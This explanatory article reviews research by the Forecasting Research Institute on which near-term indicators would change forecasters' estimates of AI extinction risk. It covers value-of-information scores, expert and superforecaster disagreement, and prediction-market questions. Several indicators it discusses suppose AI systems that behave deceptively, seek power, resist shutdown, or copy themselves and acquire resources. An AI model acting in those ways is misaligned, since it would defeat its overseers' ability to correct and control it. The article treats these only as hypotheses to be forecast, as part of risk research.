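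Eleven actual experts then took the survey, each answering three or six questions. For the questions resolving by 2030, their scores had a strong negative correlation with the proxies' ratings. The proxies had ranked a question about an AI arms race second, but the experts ranked it fifth out of seven. The experts' second-ranked question, about AI systems buying things on their own, had been picked at random from the bottom half. The proxies did moderately well on the questions resolving later.

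Some of this may be noise. With so few experts per question, a correlation across seven questions can easily have the wrong sign. The proxies' task was also hard, because they may have known that an expert worried about arms races without knowing her P(c) or P(U|c). People who talk about a danger often don't mention either number.

As a result, FRI may have rejected good questions. McCaslin and colleagues think many of the rejected 2030 questions might have scored above the average of those they kept if these experts had seen them. The filter also wrongly eliminated at least one question for the superforecasters, the one about a million deaths. FRI restored it in a supplementary survey, along with a question about AI in nuclear weapons systems, and the question about deaths got the superforecasters' highest average score.

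### The comparison with forecasting platforms

This work is worthwhile only if it produces better questions than those that already exist. FRI collected 265 AI questions from forecasting platforms, about 95% of them from Metaculus and Manifold, a site where users trade on the answers. It chose ten, mainly by how many people had engaged with them, for the superforecasters to rate. It excluded questions that asked directly about extinction from AI, and limited how many came from well-known writers, whose questions seemed to be popular because of their following.

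Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms (p = .025, so a gap this large would be unlikely if the two kinds of question were equally good). Among later questions they were eleven times as informative, but with so few questions and raters, that gap wasn't statistically significant. The superforecasters rated 13 interview questions, including the two that FRI had restored, and nine of them were more informative than any of the ten platform questions.

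The mix of topics also differed. McCaslin and colleagues labelled every question by topic, sometimes with more than one label. Harm caused by AI accounted for 20% of the labels in the interview set and 7% in the platform set. Alignment, meaning whether AI systems do what people want them to, accounted for 20% and 12%. The platforms had relatively more questions about AI progress and investment, and about politics and the economy. A member of the team also checked 31 of the experts' ideas about alignment against the platforms, and judged that existing questions fully or mostly covered only two of them. This was one person's opinion, and that person worked on the project.

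The platforms weren't trying to maximise VOI, so it isn't surprising that their questions scored lower. The popular questions included one about robot football and another about language models playing chess. The result shows that popularity is a poor guide to informativeness, but a platform might still do well if it asked its users for informative questions about AI risk.

The same seven or eight sceptical superforecasters rated all the questions, and a few extreme answers favoured the interview questions. Without the one respondent with a POM of 25% on administrative disempowerment, their advantage among 2030 questions falls to a factor of roughly six or seven. Experts rated only two of the platform questions. They ranked one of these, on whether machines will match human intelligence by 2040, third among the six later questions in their survey, ahead of three interview questions.

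The comparison also mixes the effect of interviewing with the effect of filtering. Most of the interview questions were included because someone had already rated them highly, in some cases the same superforecasters who then gave the final scores, while the platform questions were chosen for their popularity. The two interview questions that FRI picked at random from the bottom half had an average POM of 0.14%, close to the average of about 0.12% for the ten platform questions. Two questions are too few to be conclusive, but much of the ninefold advantage might come from the filter. Applying the same one-minute filter to all 265 platform questions would show how much the interviews add.

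Despite their ninefold advantage, the interview questions resolving by 2030 had an average POM of only about 1.2%, so a superforecaster who learned the answer to a typical one could expect to keep almost 99% of their uncertainty about extinction. Someone choosing which questions to follow should still prefer the interview questions, since they take no more effort to read. It is less clear whether another organisation should spend over a year producing a new set.

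### Cheaper ways to get questions

McCaslin and colleagues suggest reserving the full procedure for especially important, well-funded topics. For most purposes, they suggest shorter interviews that produce one or two finished questions each. They also suggest paying a crowd to propose or filter questions and having platforms sort questions by VOI. The study didn't test any of these proposals. Experts may not take part, since they are busy and the platforms' usual rewards, such as reputation points, mean little to them. The team also suspected that its long, technical questions would be less fun to forecast, which matters because a question is of little use without forecasts.

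Language models can now do much of the question writing. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automates roughly what FRI's writers did. Given a text such as a news article, a model with web access proposes loosely worded questions about the future, another adds resolution criteria, and others check that each question is unambiguous, resolvable and worth forecasting. The system produced 14,073 questions from 2,500 texts, and 1,499 remained after the checks and the removal of duplicates.

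A human forecaster examined 100 of these and found three that had no valid answer. Bosse and colleagues estimate from this that about 4% of the questions would need to be annulled, compared with about 8% historically on Metaculus. (With a sample of 100, the true figure could be as high as 8%.)

These checks test clarity, though, and none of them measures how much we would learn about a larger question from an answer. The study came closest to this in an experiment on 500 of the questions. A model broke each one into three to five smaller questions, researched them and forecast their answers, and a second model used the results to forecast the original. The average Brier score, a measure of squared error, fell from 0.141 to 0.132. But the smaller questions hadn't resolved yet, so the improvement came from extra research and reasoning, and perhaps from two more days of news, rather than from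 learning the answers.

Models may also be bad at predicting which questions matter to their own forecasts. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, had models forecast the same event many times and looked for factual questions to which the forecasts gave different answers. They then asked a model to predict those questions without seeing the forecasts. Across 59 basketball games and 15 Metaculus questions, its predictions overlapped with the real disagreements less than if the researchers had shuffled the two lists at random. For one game, the model suggested that free throws might be decisive, while the forecasts disagreed about, among other things, whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier match. The experiment doesn't measure VOI, because it doesn't show how far an answer would move a forecast, but it's a reason not to rely on a model's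 first list of questions.

In *CruxBench*, Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) tested machine-written questions for VOI. (Three of the six authors work at FRI.) They took 293 questions from Polymarket, a real-money prediction market, and asked eight models to write one indicator for each that would resolve within a given 30-day period. They scored each indicator by the KL divergence between the question's average market price in the 24 hours before the indicator resolved and its average in the 24 hours after. This can't give the VOI of any single indicator, because nobody can see how the price would have moved after the opposite answer. The average score over many indicators is a reasonable estimate of their average VOI if traders update coherently and if the indicators caused the price changes.

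The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 bits for an hour picked at random from the same periods. A question at even odds has one bit of uncertainty. Only three of the eight models beat random timing by a statistically significant margin. More capable models scored higher, so the newest might do better, but Dai and colleagues had to avoid models whose training data could include the outcomes.

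Small differences in wording had large effects on the scores. In one market, traders bet on whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year. Claude's indicator was whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect, while a DeepSeek model's was whether they would arrest and charge one. The arrests moved the market, and Claude's indicator scored 0.135 bits. The charges followed four days later, when traders had already taken most of the news into account, and DeepSeek's indicator scored 0.002 bits. FRI's writers face the same problem when they raise a threshold or add a panel's verdict, because everyone may already have updated their forecasts by the time the question resolves.

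None of these tests of language models concerned long-run AI risk. The method in *CruxBench* would be hard to use for extinction risk, because it depends on an active market in the ultimate question, and nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will die out. To measure the VOI of machine-written indicators of extinction risk, someone would still have to ask forecasters for conditional probabilities, as FRI did.

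## How far the best indicators would move forecasters

In July 2023, eight superforecasters answered FRI's long survey and, on average, put the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.25%. Eleven experts took a shorter version, and their average was 16.8%. The table shows the ten questions that ranked in the top four for their period in at least one group.

| Indicator | By | Superforecasters: P(c) | Relative risk | POM | Experts: P(c) | Relative risk | POM |
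|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative disempowerment | 2030 | 16% | 13.4 | 3.55% | 37% | 1.9 | 1.26% |
| Deep-learning revenue doubles every two years | 2030 | 33% | 2.5 | 1.68% | 17% | 1.2 | 0.64% |
| Extinction-level pathogens look feasible | 2030 | 39% | 1.9 | 1.37% | 25% | 0.8 | 0.18% |
| A leading lab's AI behaves deceptively | 2030 | 32% | 3.2 | 0.98% | 66% | 1.1 | 0.85% |
| AI systems do large-scale purchasing on their own | 2030 | 35% | 1.0 | 0.02% | 54% | 1.6 | 0.98% |
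| Machines match human intelligence | 2040 | 53% | 1.0 | 0.14% | 60% | 1.4 | 4.19% |
| AI kills over a million people, weak response | 2050 | 6% | 23.2 | 6.34% | – | – | – |
| Developers try to shut down a power-seeking AI | 2050 | 38% | 2.4 | 1.59% | 54% | 1.4 | 3.00% |
| High AI spending, alignment hard, little political attention | 2070 | 38% | 1.3 | 0.54% | 19% | 4.2 | 10.19% |
| No aligned AGI | 2070 | 34% | 0.8 | 0.37% | 46% | 1.5 | 14.71% |

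McCaslin and colleagues averaged each column separately, so combining a group's P(c) and relative risk won't give its POM. The experts didn't rate the question about a million deaths.

Administrative disempowerment ranked first among the 2030 questions for both groups, with a POM of 1.26% in one and 3.55% in the other. If an indicator has a 50% chance of coming true, a POM of 1.26% means it would move a forecaster whose risk estimate is 17% up to about 21% or down to about 13%. A POM of 3.55% means it would move a forecaster at 0.25% up to about 0.42% or down to about 0.08%. These changes aren't trivial, but the first forecaster would still think the risk was serious after either outcome, and the second would still be a sceptic.

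Beyond that question, the groups agreed on very little. Across the 13 questions that both rated, the correlation between their rankings is about 0.04, where zero would mean no relation. McCaslin and colleagues note that three questions scored in the top half for both groups, but two random rankings would overlap about as much.

The superforecasters tended to favour questions about concrete harm. The experts found questions about how capable AI systems become and whether anyone manages to align them more informative. They would learn less from a case of deceptive AI, because they already gave it a 66% chance and would raise their estimates of AI risk by only about a tenth if it happened.

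If "No aligned AGI" resolved as yes, the experts would raise their estimates by half, while the superforecasters would lower theirs by a fifth. The question resolves as yes if all the AGI systems in 2070 are misaligned, but also if nobody has built one. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters mostly had the second possibility in mind, and a world without AGI is fairly safe from AI.

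### Why the experts learned more from later questions

The experts' average POM was 0.63% for the questions resolving by 2030 and 5.9% for those resolving between 2040 and 2070. If the two sets were equally informative, a gap this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time (p = .043). The gap remains when any single question or respondent is removed. For a forecaster who starts at 17% and an indicator equally likely to resolve either way, these scores correspond to moving by about 3 and 8.5 percentage points, respectively.

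The experts thought the two sets about equally likely to come true, at 42% and 44% on average. But a yes answer would multiply their estimates by an average of 1.2 for the earlier questions and 1.8 for the later ones.

The superforecasters' averages did not differ clearly between the earlier interview questions (1.2%) and the later ones (1.5%). Without the question about a million deaths, the later average would be about 0.6%.

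The most useful evidence would arrive late partly because more will have happened by 2070 than by 2030. Anyone forecasting in 2070 can look up how the 2030 questions resolved, so the best possible question about 2070 must be at least as informative as the best possible question about 2030. Not every late question is a good one, though. The experts' average for the 2050 question about declining charity, corruption and autocracy was only 0.25%.

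The nature of the danger may matter more. The experts' two highest-scoring questions concern how hard it is to align very capable systems, and nobody can test the alignment of a system that doesn't exist yet. An accident with a weaker system in 2028 would be some evidence about a much stronger one in 2045, but people could reasonably disagree about how much, depending on whether they expect developers to have fixed the fault by then.

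Another, less useful reason for the high scores is that the answer to a question resolving in 2070 can carry some information about whether humanity has survived until then. A "no" to "No aligned AGI", for example, requires a panel of experts and a survey of living researchers. Suppose an expert puts the risk at 17%, with 12 points of it falling before 2070. If humanity is still around in 2070, her estimate drops to under 6% even if she learns nothing else. Her uncertainty would fall a great deal, but largely because the period she was most worried about had ended.

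FRI's filtering may also have widened the gap. The proxies predicted the experts' views much better for the later questions, so the experts may have seen a decent selection of later questions but a poor selection of early ones. The result is therefore good evidence about the questions in the survey but weaker evidence about near-term indicators in general.

### Combining several indicators

Nobody has to rely on a single indicator, and someone following a dozen of them might hope to add up their scores. For the superforecasters, the questions on administrative disempowerment, pathogens, a million deaths and power-seeking have POMs that total 12.9%. The right total could be lower or higher than this, because

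VOI(A and B) = VOI(A) + VOI(B, given A)

The last term is the value the second answer would add for someone who already had the first, and it can differ a lot from the VOI of B alone.

The forecaster from the earlier examples puts the risk at 3% and would raise it to 12% after a warning shot that has a 10% chance of happening. The POM of this indicator is 7.3%. A second indicator with the same numbers would add nothing if both questions were about the same event, so the pair's POM would still be 7.3%.

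Suppose instead that, whether or not the world is headed for extinction, one event happening doesn't change the chance of the other. Her numbers imply that each event has a 40% chance in a world headed for extinction and a 9% chance otherwise. The pair is then worth 14.2%, just under the 14.6% she would get by adding their separate values. Her forecast of extinction would rise to about 38% if both events happened and fall to 1.3% if neither did.

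Two indicators can also be worth far more together than apart. A forecaster might put the risk from powerful AI at 6% if only one of two rival countries has it, and at zero if both or neither do. If each country independently has an even chance of getting it, learning about one country leaves her at 3%, so each question alone has a POM of zero. Learning both answers would move her to either 6% or zero, which gives the pair a combined POM of 15.8%.

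McCaslin and colleagues point out that separate forecasts for each condition in a compound question can't show whether the conditions reinforce one another or overlap. Of the ten alignment questions in which their experts combined themes in a new way, eight joined the conditions with "and", including the question on spending, alignment and political attention, which scored 10.19% with the experts.

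Multiplying relative risks is no safer. The superforecasters' average multiples for the four questions above have a product of about 1,400, which would raise a 0.25% chance of extinction to more than 350%.

So FRI asked directly about combinations of answers. Four yes-or-no questions have sixteen possible combinations. In February and March 2024, with a follow-up in May, seven of the superforecasters estimated the probability of each combination and the chance of extinction if it occurred. The sixteen probabilities had to add up to 100%. FRI also showed each person the overall chance of extinction that their answers implied.

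The combined tree starts from an average of 0.94%. If all four events happened, the estimate would rise to 10.7 times that average, or about 10%. If none of them happened, it would fall to 0.3 times the starting average, or just under 0.3%.

FRI also published a simpler version with only the pathogen question and the question about a million deaths. The superforecasters gave a 2.82% chance that both would resolve yes, which would raise their average estimate of AI extinction risk from 0.94% to 6.21%. If both resolved no, the estimate would fall by about half. Multiplying 2.82% by 6.21% gives 0.175%, which is less than a fifth of the 0.94% total. By these estimates, at least one of the two questions would resolve no in more than four-fifths of the futures in which AI causes extinction.

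All four events together multiply the risk by 10.7, less than the average multiple of 13.4 for administrative disempowerment alone, because the two figures are averaged differently. The 13.4 is an average of individual multiples, including one sceptic's hundredfold update. For the tree, FRI averaged the probabilities before calculating the multiple, which gives more influence to people with high estimates. One of the seven superforecasters was at 4.2% by that point in the tree, which alone adds 0.6 points to the average, so the tree largely reflects that person's views.

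### How stable the answers are

The rankings are also fragile. One respondent's strong opinion raised the superforecasters' score for the question about a million deaths, just as the 25% respondent raised the score for administrative disempowerment from about 0.5% to 3.55%. After correcting for the number of comparisons, McCaslin and colleagues found no significant difference between any two questions in either group. The difference closest to significance, between the experts' highest and lowest scores among the later questions (14.71% and 0.25%), had a p-value of .638.

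The researchers also checked the rankings by resampling, repeatedly drawing new samples from the existing answers and ranking the questions again. Administrative disempowerment beat the other 2030 questions in 83% of these comparisons for the superforecasters and 87% for the experts. This is mildly reassuring, but resampling can't show how a different set of people would have answered. The pathogen question had the widest support among the superforecasters, although nobody gave it a POM above 5.2%. For every question in the survey, at least one respondent would have learned little or nothing from the answer.

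Some of the superforecasters' scores also changed a great deal between the filtering round, when they spent about a minute on each question, and the long survey two months later. For the 2030 questions, the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.03. The respondent whose POM for administrative disempowerment was 25% in the long survey had given answers that implied 1.8% in the filtering round. The same person's POM for the pathogen question fell from 43% to 1.2%, although FRI had finished writing that question's criteria in the meantime. In the filtering round, every superforecaster's answers gave the question on deep-learning revenue a POM of zero, yet it ranked second among the 2030 questions in the long survey.

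The scores for the later questions look much steadier, with an overall correlation of 0.99. Much of that correlation probably comes from one person giving an extreme answer about a million deaths both times. For the lower-scoring questions, the correlations were between 0.1 and 0.4.

Twenty minutes of thought ought to change some one-minute guesses, so such changes don't make the considered answers worthless. Repeating the long survey with the same people would be a better test of those answers. But the quick scores decided which questions reached the long survey, so their instability matters for the final list.

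Some estimates for the ultimate question also changed between the main survey and the scenario survey. One superforecaster went from 0.1% to 0.4% and another from 1% to 4.2%, while the other five kept their estimates. McCaslin and colleagues cite these two increases to explain why the average rose from 0.25% to 0.94%, but the increases don't account for all of the rise. They total 3.5 percentage points, or half a point per person across the seven, which would bring the average to about 0.8% at most. The rest presumably arose because FRI averaged the probabilities of the scenarios separately from the chances of extinction within them.

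Even so, both people roughly quadrupled their estimates within a year, although none of the four events in the tree had happened. Among the superforecasters, only two of the 15 questions had an average multiple that large, and in both cases one respondent accounted for most of it.

McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the forecasters may have changed their minds because of the news of those months or because they had thought through sixteen scenarios. If it was the news, events outside the list of indicators moved them more than most of the listed events were expected to. If it was the exercise, their estimates depend heavily on how someone asks for them. Either way, anyone who re-surveys forecasters after an indicator resolves will need to separate its effect from changes that would have happened anyway, for example by surveying them shortly before and shortly after it resolves.

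### The same questions in public

More forecasters would help with some of this. In August 2024, McCaslin and colleagues invited the public to forecast the ultimate question and four of the indicators on Metaculus. They added four conditional pairs, in which forecasters estimate the chance of extinction if an indicator comes true and the chance if it doesn't.

In January 2025, the Metaculus question *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?* (lbiii, 2024) had only 44 forecasters, with a median of 1% and a mean of 19.1%. These figures imply that the upper half of the forecasters averaged at least 37%. So the public crowd was at least as divided as FRI's two groups, unless some of those answers were careless or jokes. By late October 2025, the question had 76 forecasters and stood at 2%.

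Fewer people forecast the indicators. Metaculus' question *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* had 16 forecasters in January 2025 and stood at 7.9%, half the superforecasters' average and about a fifth of the experts'. *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down due to exhibiting power-seeking behavior?*, also on Metaculus, had 12 forecasters in October 2024 and stood at 70%, well above both groups' averages.

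The Metaculus version of the question about a million deaths is whether the policy response will be insufficient if AI kills that many people. In October 2025, 34 forecasters put the probability at 80%. This isn't comparable with the superforecasters' 6%, which is the probability that the deaths occur and the response is insufficient. But it suggests that the Metaculus forecasters wouldn't expect even a very large disaster to make governments do enough.

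For conditional pairs with actual numbers, there is Manifold's *Conditional on the following events*, which uses the same ultimate question. In May 2026 it gave these chances of extinction:

| Indicator | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative disempowerment by 2030 | 34% | 8% |
| Deep-learning revenue doubles every two years to 2030 | 13% | 5% |
| Shutdown of a power-seeking AI by 2050 | 45% | 13% |
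| Insufficient response to an AI catastrophe by 2050 | 66% | 4% |

Only two people had traded on it, and the numbers are inconsistent. The revenue pair implies that the overall risk is at most 13%, because the overall figure has to lie between the two branches. By the same reasoning, the shutdown pair implies that it is at least 13%. If the chance of a shutdown is 70%, as Metaculus estimates, the shutdown pair puts the overall risk at about 35%, well above that maximum. The table shows what a public conditional tree could look like, but it provides almost no evidence about extinction.

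### Whether such probabilities can guide anyone

A larger crowd would reduce the noise, but it wouldn't answer a more basic objection. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay they reissued in October 2026, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no validated model or method supports estimates of extinction risk from AI. They think the estimates are also misleading, because people are used to probabilities that are based on such a method.

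Narayanan and Kapoor start with the ways a forecaster could convince a sceptic. One is to count similar past cases. A car insurer, for example, looks at accidents among similar drivers. Choosing a somewhat different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. For extinction by AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps with the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will develop superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

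Another way to estimate a probability is to work from a theory. This helps with asteroid impacts, which are purely physical events, but they see no comparable theory for AI. That leaves personal judgment, and they warn that the resulting probability may be only a guess.

Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly concerned about governments relying on these forecasts. Restricting the open release of AI models, for example, would hurt the people and companies that benefit from them. In a liberal democracy, the government owes those people reasons they could accept, and a forecaster's estimate of 10% isn't such a reason. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasting in general. Narayanan even advises FRI's long-running panel of AI experts, and both accept in the essay that forecasts of extinction from AI may be useful to researchers and private decision-makers.

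This matters for the ratings because every POM depends on P(U). McCaslin and colleagues concede much of the point, noting that most research on forecasting accuracy covers two years or less and that nobody knows whether people's conditional forecasts are accurate. Many of their forecasters struggled at first to give logically possible answers.

The most promising reply is that a change in an estimate can be informative even if its level isn't. A bathroom scale that reads ten pounds too heavy still shows whether you have lost weight. Suppose two people agree that an event has a 40% chance of happening in a world headed for extinction and a 10% chance otherwise. If it happens, the one who put the risk of extinction at 0.25% should move to about 1%, and the one who put it at 16.8% should move to about 45%. Each has multiplied their odds by four. Both could be right that the event is four times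 as likely in a world headed for extinction, even though at least one of them must be badly wrong about the level of risk.

This works in principle, but neither the 40% in the example nor the 0.25% is based on past cases, because nobody has observed a sample of worlds headed for extinction and counted how often the event occurred. FRI's data also give little support. If people disagreed only about the level, we'd expect the two groups to make similar relative updates, except that high estimates have less room to rise. But the pathogen question would raise the superforecasters' estimates by 90% on average and lower the experts' by 20%. And for the 2030 questions, the superforecasters' quick and considered values of P(U|c) correlated at only 0.2.

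Another reply is that governments can't avoid judging the risk. A minister who decides against restricting AI models is also acting on a view of it, even if she doesn't put a number on it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that governments have to set priorities and that concrete evidence may come too late. This seems a good reason for officials to write down their guesses and work out what would change them. But they would still be guesses rather than measurements, so they couldn't justify a costly policy to someone who doesn't share them.

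Near-term indicators could also provide a little of the validation that Narayanan and Kapoor find missing. After 2030, anyone will be able to score the forecasts for P(c). McCaslin and colleagues also propose asking the same forecasters for new estimates of extinction risk, to see whether the estimates changed as the forecasters had predicted. If a forecaster said an event would double her estimate but doesn't change it when the event happens, she either misjudged her own views or learned something else in the meantime. If she does double it, she has shown that she can predict her own reactions, though doubling it could still be a mistake.

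## Looking for indicators that would settle disagreement

In *Conditional Trees*, the concerned experts and the sceptical superforecasters answered separately, and most of the questions that would be very informative for one group would be of little use to the other. FRI had already brought the two sides together in April and May 2023 for an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree try to describe each other's views fairly and to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. Twenty-two people spent eight weeks looking for questions resolving by 2030 that would bring their estimates closer together. By their own forecasts, the answer to the best question would narrow a typical gap of about 23 percentage points by about one point.

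Rosenberg and colleagues published the full results in 2024 and a version in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025, titled *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

### The two camps

FRI picked eleven sceptics from the 2022 tournament who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and had stood out for explaining their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers whom FRI expected to put the risk above 10%. FRI started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, and then searched more widely.

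The ultimate question, a little broader than the one in *Conditional Trees*, was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant extinction, or a collapse that keeps either the population below one million or annual world output below $1 trillion for at least a million years.

The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. FRI gave the sceptics essays on AI risk, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other camp, where they summarised each other's views and tried to find cruxes. The rest of the argument took place on a private forum, where moderators stepped in a few times when it turned combative.

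| | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The medians ended five points closer, but little of this was due to the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited policy responses to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were taking the risk more seriously than these participants had expected.

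### What each camp wanted to know

The calls and the forum produced about 250 ideas, including FRI's own. Every two weeks, FRI turned about eleven of the most promising into forecasting questions, and participants spent up to ten minutes on each, estimating P(c) and P(U|c). There were 33 of these quick questions. Participants spent about an hour on each of four more questions, some of which were longer versions of the quick ones.

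The table lists each camp's five most informative questions resolving by 2030, ranked by median VOI. Each number is a separate median, so the numbers in a row may not be consistent with one another.

| Camp | Question | P(c) | Risk if yes | Risk if no | POM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | Median superforecaster puts AI risk at 5% or more | 5% | 1.00% | 0.02% | 1.15% |
| Sceptics | Superforecasters think technology able to cause extinction is at least 90% likely by 2100 | 20% | 0.75% | 0.19% | 0.45% |
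| Sceptics | AI swings a democratic election on its own initiative | 0.3% | 1.00% | 0.10% | 0.03% |
| Sceptics | Developers try to shut down a power-seeking AI | 5% | 0.20% | 0.12% | 0.04% |
| Sceptics | US and China join a body for AI safety standards | 15% | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.03% |
| Concerned | Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 32.4% | 2.43% |
| Concerned | Two major powers at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 18.9% | 2.04% |
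| Concerned | Evaluators find dangerous autonomous abilities (one-hour version) | 25% | 25% | 22.8% | 1.35% |
| Concerned | The same (ten-minute version) | 40% | 20% | 12% | 1.74% |
| Concerned | Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 23.8% | 1.51% |

Both camps would learn most from whether people like themselves changed their minds. They cared less about the other side's authorities. Of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers, seven wouldn't change their estimates at all. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants took a change of mind among trusted peers as a sign of persuasive new evidence. This makes sense, but it limits how useful such questions are. If the superforecasters all moved to 5%, an outsider would know that something had alarmed them but not what, and the superforecasters could hardly cite their own change of mind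 as the evidence.

Several popular questions had no value for the median member of either camp, including whether the American economy would grow by 4% a year, whether the government would require tests before companies release AI systems, and whether AI would become a partisan issue. Neither median participant would have learned anything from published examples of *instrumental convergence*, the tendency of systems with different final goals to adopt the same sub-goals, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown, even though both camps considered the idea important. One participant thought such examples would be easy to produce, and another said the answer depended entirely on who was judging.

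Some questions mattered a great deal to individuals, though the group medians don't show it. If each person could learn the answer to their own best question, the median POM would be 5.3% for the concerned and 9.5% for the sceptics. These figures are probably somewhat inflated, because choosing the highest of more than thirty hurried answers tends to select mistaken answers as well as insightful ones.

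### The evaluator question

The question that did most to bring the camps together was whether METR (formerly ARC Evals) or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced models can make workable plans to copy themselves, can acquire resources, and can avoid being shut down outside a controlled setting. METR tests whether AI systems have abilities that could make them catastrophically dangerous.

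FRI calculated VOD, the expected change in disagreement, for all 121 pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. One of the two versions of the evaluator question was the most convergent crux for 49 pairs. The runner-up, a question about an AI that writes and deploys better AI-writing software without permission, was the most convergent for seven.

For the long version, the pair with the median percentage reduction in disagreement were a sceptic with the alias Blake and a concerned participant with the alias Yael:

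| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk estimate today | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

A yes would widen the gap between them by almost eight percentage points, and a no would narrow it by 3.5. Combining their two probabilities in the usual way for VOD gives a yes about a 22% chance, so the expected gap is 21.7 points, one point less than today's. Rosenberg and colleagues report an expected narrowing of 1.22 points. They seem to have applied the 5.35% fall in the logarithmic measure of disagreement to the gap in percentage points, which doesn't shrink by the same percentage.

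Yael has no reason to expect even that one point of convergence. At her own 31.5% probability of a yes, the expected gap is still 22.7 points. Blake puts the probability at only 15%, so he expects her to be reassured more often than she expects to be, and on his estimate the gap would shrink by 1.8 points. All the convergence depends on Yael having overestimated the chance that evaluators find these abilities.

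The gap between two people's risk estimates is expected to shrink more when they disagree more about the chance of a yes. Flint, a sceptic, put that chance at 1%, and Riley, who was concerned, put it at 55%. Their expected gap shrinks from 28.9 to 23.9 percentage points. But after a no, Riley would still put the risk at 24%, more than twenty times Flint's estimate.

Many sceptics had said that they distrusted theoretical arguments and wanted to see dangerous behaviour in practice. A yes to this question would raise their median estimate tenfold, but only to 1%, and the median sceptic thought a yes had a 1% chance of happening. One sceptic, James, didn't think a yes would show much danger, because the models might barely meet the criteria and could do so without harming anyone, and people would probably respond by improving their safeguards.

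The concerned participants disagreed among themselves about what a yes would mean. Xander would add ten points because it would mean that dangerous AI was coming sooner. Zoe would be slightly less worried, because it would be a hopeful sign that evaluators were good enough to find such abilities by 2030. A no would reassure most of them a little, since AI would have gone through several more years of progress without showing these abilities. The sceptics expect a no already, so it would leave their median at 0.1%. After either answer, the camps' medians would still be more than 20 points apart.

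The two camps also disagree about how much the sceptics stand to learn. The sceptics' median VOI for the long version is about 120 times as large when calculated with the concerned camp's probabilities for a yes as it is with the sceptics' own.

### Why some answers would widen the gap

The next table shows the five questions with the highest median VOD across pairs, in order, followed by the three most divergent. The last column gives the median expected fall in disagreement as a percentage of current disagreement, using the logarithmic measure.

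| Question | P(c), sceptics | P(c), concerned | Expected fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find dangerous abilities (one hour) | 1% | 25% | 5.4% |
| AI becomes 100 times more efficient within a month | 2% | 15% | 1.4% |
| AI-controlled robot assembles a complex model car | 5% | 20% | 2.8% |
| AI forecasts better than a team of superforecasters | 19% | 33% | 0.7% |
| Evaluators find dangerous abilities (ten minutes) | 1% | 40% | 5.7% |
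| US adopts four of twelve proposed AI policies | 15% | 65% | −7.1% |
| World economy grows over 15% in a year, by 2070 | 2% | 43% | −5.3% |
| Alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% | 20% | −10.3% |

In every row, the concerned camp thinks the event more likely than the sceptics do, as it did for 30 of the 37 questions. The rows differ in whether the event would worry the concerned camp. If an alarming event that they half expected doesn't happen, they lower their estimates and move towards the sceptics, but if a reassuring event doesn't happen, they become more worried and move away. Riley would go from 30% to about 34% if the alignment researchers didn't change their minds, while a sceptic called Claire would stay at one in a billion.

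The policy question is a useful check on this explanation. FRI later asked an hour-long version that required five policies instead of four. This time the sceptics thought a yes was more likely than the concerned group did (50% to 36%), and the VOD changed from clearly negative to very slightly positive.

The growth question had the highest POM of any question for the concerned camp, at 8.9%. The camps' forecasts for it didn't overlap, since the lowest concerned forecast was 15% and the highest sceptical one was 11.2%. But the question is a weaker crux than it looks, because participants disagreed about what such growth would mean. Across both camps, ten would raise their risk estimates, eight would lower them and four would leave them unchanged. Some thought an AI-driven boom would show that people can control very powerful systems, and others thought it would show how close the danger was.

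### Did they misunderstand each other?

After the 2022 tournament, some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly heard the case for AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues tested this by asking participants to list the best arguments on each side, and found that each camp's summary of the other's arguments mostly matched the other's own. Both camps wrote, for example, that the sceptics doubted AI could kill everyone and that the concerned camp thought alignment was a hard technical problem.

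They call this moderate evidence against misunderstanding in their summary and strong evidence in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems more accurate, because they judged the match themselves and some participants complained that the other camp had misunderstood them. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary also noticed that the sceptics' version of the concerned case left out the first argument on the concerned camp's own list, that humanity's survival requires many things to go right.

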